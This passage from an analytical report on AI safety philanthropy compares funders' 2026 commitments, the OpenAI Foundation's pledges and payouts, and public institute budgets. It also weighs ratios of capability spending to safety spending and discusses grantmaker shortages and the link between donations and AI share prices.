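| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
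| Smaller funders | About 25 | About 60 |
| Total | About 550 | About 1,800 |

Many of these figures are guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder gave it through another. The figure for Longview, which mainly advises rich donors, assumes that the second half of 2026 matches the first. The bulletin's 2025 total for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own, probably because it includes a wider range of grants.

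The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is the only large funder that isn't growing. It plans to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026.

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours. If the 2026 estimate is right, giving has grown 200-fold in nine years, or about 80 percent a year.

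These totals leave out election spending because it pays for campaigns rather than research, testing or protection, though it may lead to safety laws. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on US races in the 2026 election cycle, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives in a year.

### Pledged, granted and spent

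The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, shows how far apart a pledge and a payment can be.

| Stage | Amount | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assets at the end of 2025 | $167 billion | Almost all OpenAI shares and rights to shares |
| Pledged in October 2025 | $25 billion, with no deadline | Health and AI resilience |
| Granted in 2025 | $41 million | Almost all for community groups |
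| Approved in the eight months to December 2026 | $1 billion | All causes |
| Paid out of that $1 billion | Several hundred million dollars | All causes |

The figures for assets and 2025 grants come from a tax filing that the New York Times obtained, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* gives the amounts approved and paid in 2026.

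The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* says that $40.5 million went to 208 community organisations in 2025. None of that money seems to have gone to AI safety. The Foundation gave another $50 million to 163 non-profits in October 2026, for work such as local journalism and the arts (*Supporting Communities*, 2026).

Even the OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" programme covers more than AI safety. Its *Resilience in the age of AI* lists four parts: preventing engineered pandemics, protecting critical computer systems, making AI models safe, and addressing AI's effects on young people. Coefficient counts its biosecurity grants separately, and they came to more than $150 million in 2026. Adding up the two funders' categories would therefore include pandemic prevention for the OpenAI Foundation but not for Coefficient.

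The $1 billion the OpenAI Foundation approved is 0.6 percent of its assets. US law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5 percent of their assets each year, which would be about $8 billion for a fund this size. The rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it isn't legally a private foundation.

Coefficient's totals are commitments too, and its grantees will spend some of the money in later years. In 2026 its staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab. The two grants add about $138 million to the 2026 total but pay for only about $58 million of work a year. When commitments are growing this fast, spending must be well below them.

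### Public institutes

Governments spend much less on AI safety than philanthropic funders do. The best-funded public body is the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and does its own research. Its budget was about £66 million (nearly $90 million) a year in 2025, and the government allocated it £240 million for the following few years in the 2025 spending review. Coefficient's commitments in August 2026 were about four times the institute's annual budget.

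The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is far smaller. Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2024. The European Commission set aside about €46.5 million to launch its AI Office that year, but the office also promotes the use of AI in Europe, so only part of its budget is safety spending.

These bodies can do things that donors can't. For instance, the AI Office can demand information from companies and fine them. But the bodies' budgets depend on yearly political decisions, as the budgets of the aviation and chemical safety agencies did.

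### Giving compared with capital spending

Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta invested about $250 billion in 2024 and $410 billion in 2025. In February 2026 they planned to invest about $650 billion that year. Most of this money pays for data centres and chips, but it also covers Amazon's warehouses and computing unrelated to AI.

| Year | Capital spending by the four companies, $ billion | Coefficient's AI safety commitments, $ million | Commitments per $1,000 of capital spending |
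| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 250 | 168 | $0.67 |
| 2025 | 410 | 351 | $0.86 |
| 2026 | 650 (planned) | 1,000 | $1.54 |

Coefficient's giving more than doubled relative to capital spending in two years. The companies may well have exceeded their February plans, but they would have had to invest nearly $1.2 trillion in 2026 to bring the ratio back down to its 2025 level. The combined giving of all the private funders in the bulletin rose from about $1.30 to $2.80 per $1,000 of capital spending.

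On this measure, safety money has been catching up during the boom. But it started extremely low, and a few donors account for most of the rise. The comparison also doesn't cover safety work inside the AI companies.

### The ratios in circulation

Published ratios of capability spending to safety spending differ by a factor of 100, though people often quote just one. One widely copied web page gives a ratio of 10,000 to 1. The same page lists capability investment of more than $100 billion and safety spending of $250 million to $400 million, which works out to between 250 to 1 and 400 to 1. At that level of safety spending, a ratio of 10,000 to 1 would require capability investment of $2.5 trillion to $4 trillion.

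*Safety Spending at Scale*, from the same online project, puts the ratio at between 100:1 and 150:1. It estimates safety spending at $700 million to $1.25 billion a year, including $400 million to $700 million of work inside the labs. Dividing $100 billion by that range gives between 80:1 and 143:1, so this ratio at least roughly fits the paper's own inputs.

The inputs are shaky, however. By the page's estimate, employing dedicated safety researchers costs $550 million to $1.3 billion a year, which would leave nothing in the safety total for compute. Anthropic's safety research alone may now use compute worth about $1.4 billion a year, based on the rough calculation from its July measurement. The page's $100 billion for capability investment is also much too low if it is meant to include data centres, since four companies invested four times that amount in 2025.

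The ratio depends on the denominator, so the next table uses three different totals for 2026. OpenAI's compute budget of $50 billion and Anthropic's annual rate of $40 billion add up to $90 billion. If 60 percent of that goes to research, as Epoch AI estimated for Anthropic in 2025, the two labs' research compute is $54 billion. Salaries and data might add another quarter, which would bring their research budgets to about $68 billion, but neither company publishes this figure.

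| Divided by | 2026 estimate, $ billion | Ratio to outside donations ($1.8 billion) | Ratio if labs' safety compute is included ($5 billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital spending by four technology companies | 650 | 360 to 1 | 130 to 1 |
| Research budgets of OpenAI and Anthropic | 68 | 38 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
| Research compute of OpenAI and Anthropic | 54 | 30 to 1 | 11 to 1 |

The last column applies Anthropic's 6 percent safety share to both labs' research compute, which adds about $3.2 billion. OpenAI's true share could be quite different.

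Capital spending is the right total for measuring how much society invests in expanding AI per dollar it gives to make AI safe. It's a poor guide to research priorities because most data centres serve customers, and a company that builds one for its cloud business hasn't chosen it over a safety project.

Research budgets are useful for measuring how much of the effort to understand and improve AI goes to safety. Research compute is a narrower measure, which shows whether safety researchers could run experiments on anything like the scale of capability researchers. For that purpose, it would be better to count only the compute that outside groups buy, which must be much less than $1.8 billion. These totals also overlap because the labs rent much of their compute from the companies building the data centres, so adding them together would count some spending twice.

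Using the third total instead of the first changes the ratio twelvefold, even though safety spending stays the same. The total behind the 360 to 1 ratio is the wrong one for judging whether labs neglect safety, and the total behind the 11 to 1 ratio is the wrong one for judging whether society does.

### Is money still the limit?

Many funders say they could give more if they had more people to find and assess projects. Hazell (2026) guessed in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time. If they had $1 billion a year to give, each would have to direct between $17 million and $33 million of it.

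Hazell, who had just left Coefficient, had regularly seen promising proposals wait too long or get rejected because nobody had time to assess them properly. Coefficient had also paused its open call for AI governance proposals, partly to free up staff. According to 80,000 Hours, Coefficient managing director Luke Muehlhauser says that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year.

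There is some evidence that shortages of both grantmakers and good projects have limited AI safety funding. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Coefficient Giving when it was called Open Philanthropy, agreed that limited staff capacity had held back its giving. But when his team looked for opportunities it had missed, it was surprised to find few excellent projects that were ready to start. Coefficient now says there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

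These accounts come from people with a reason to stress the shortage. Hazell and 80,000 Hours were both encouraging readers to become grantmakers, and Coefficient, which is hiring, is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours. That doesn't make them wrong, but Coefficient's own record suggests that the shortage constrained grantmaking less than they implied. Coefficient nearly tripled its commitments in a year, partly by removing steps from its approval process. A typical grant now needs only one person's approval besides the main investigator's. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety.

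Funding can grow faster than recipients' ability to use it well. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute. The effect of the grant is therefore partly to move an experienced researcher from one safety organisation to another. If many grants work this way, funding could double while the amount of safety work grows much less.

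But more money can attract new people. *Safety Spending at Scale* puts senior researchers' pay at $800,000 to $2 million at AI labs and $250,000 to $600,000 at safety organisations. It estimates that closing half of the pay gap across the field would cost $300 million to $500 million a year, which donors could now afford. Some of the apparent shortage of people may therefore exist only at current salaries. Donors can also fund compute without hiring many people, and Coefficient encourages its grantees to ask for larger compute budgets.

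The same page guesses how much of each budget the field could use productively.

| Annual safety funding | Share used productively | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1–2 billion | 70–85% | Too few researchers |
| $2–5 billion | 50–70% | Researchers and infrastructure |
| $5–10 billion | 40–60% | Too few capable organisations |
| $10–30 billion | 30–50% | Unclear what to research |
| Over $30 billion | 20–40% | Difficulty of the problem |

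Extra money still buys some productive work when the productive share falls. At the midpoint of each range, $2 billion would pay for $1.55 billion of productive work and $5 billion would pay for $3 billion. The additional $3 billion would buy about $1.45 billion of productive work, or 48 cents for each dollar. Between $30 billion and $50 billion, that falls to about 15 cents. The percentages are little more than guesses, but each additional dollar will probably buy less.

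Low funding in the past may have caused today's shortage of people. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* describes how a $143,000 grant in 2023 started Timaeus, a research group that later merged into Resolution. Hazell gives the example of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. MATS received its first $250,000 in 2019, when it was a student side project, and its first group had five fellows. It now trains around 100 people at a time and runs several groups a year.

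Both examples are successes chosen by people who favour this kind of grant, and including failed projects would make the returns look smaller. Still, organisations and researchers take years to develop, so the field could probably have absorbed more money in 2026 if donors had spent more in 2019. Coefficient gives this delay as a reason to spend quickly now, before a possible wave of new donations.

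### Money that rises and falls with AI companies

Most of that new money would come from AI companies. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, who led climate work at the payments company Stripe, that Anthropic staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year to all causes once both companies have gone public. If a twentieth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive about $2 billion to $5 billion a year, more than all the private funders in the bulletin combined expected to give in 2026.

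Philanthropic money for AI safety follows capability investment with a delay. When investors pay more for shares in an AI company, its founders, staff and early backers become richer on paper. They can give much of this wealth away only once they can sell shares, often several months after the company goes public. They then need time to choose projects, and the projects need time to hire. Even very generous donors would therefore fund safety some years after the surge that made them rich.

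A fall in share prices would also reduce donations. If AI share prices halved, the OpenAI Foundation would lose more than $80 billion. If it gave away 1 percent of its assets each year, its annual grants would fall from about $1.7 billion to $0.8 billion.

Whether safety's share of spending would also fall depends on how much capability investment changes. If donations halved while capability investment fell by only a quarter, the ratio of donations to investment would fall by a third. If investment instead fell by 60 percent, the ratio would rise by a quarter. In either case, people would still need protection from the models that companies had already built.

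The Future Fund, which drew its money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started in February 2022 and soon became one of the largest new funders of work on AI risk. By September it had committed about $160 million across its causes. When FTX collapsed in November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its grants. FTX was a fraud, so its collapse was more sudden and complete than an ordinary crash would be.

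Coefficient Giving is less exposed to a fall in AI shares than the OpenAI Foundation, but it is still exposed because Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, now Meta, one of the biggest investors in AI. In 2025, Coefficient directed more than $200 million across all causes from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. More donors reduce this risk only if their wealth comes from different sources, and the new donors AI safety groups expect are mostly shareholders in the same few companies.

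Donors could limit a crash's effect on their giving by selling shares early and investing the money elsewhere, or by paying multi-year grants up front. But founders and foundations that want to keep control of a company have a reason not to sell, as do people who expect its shares to keep rising. Government money could replace some of the lost donations, but the UK institute's annual budget would cover only about a tenth of what the OpenAI Foundation would stop giving in the example above.
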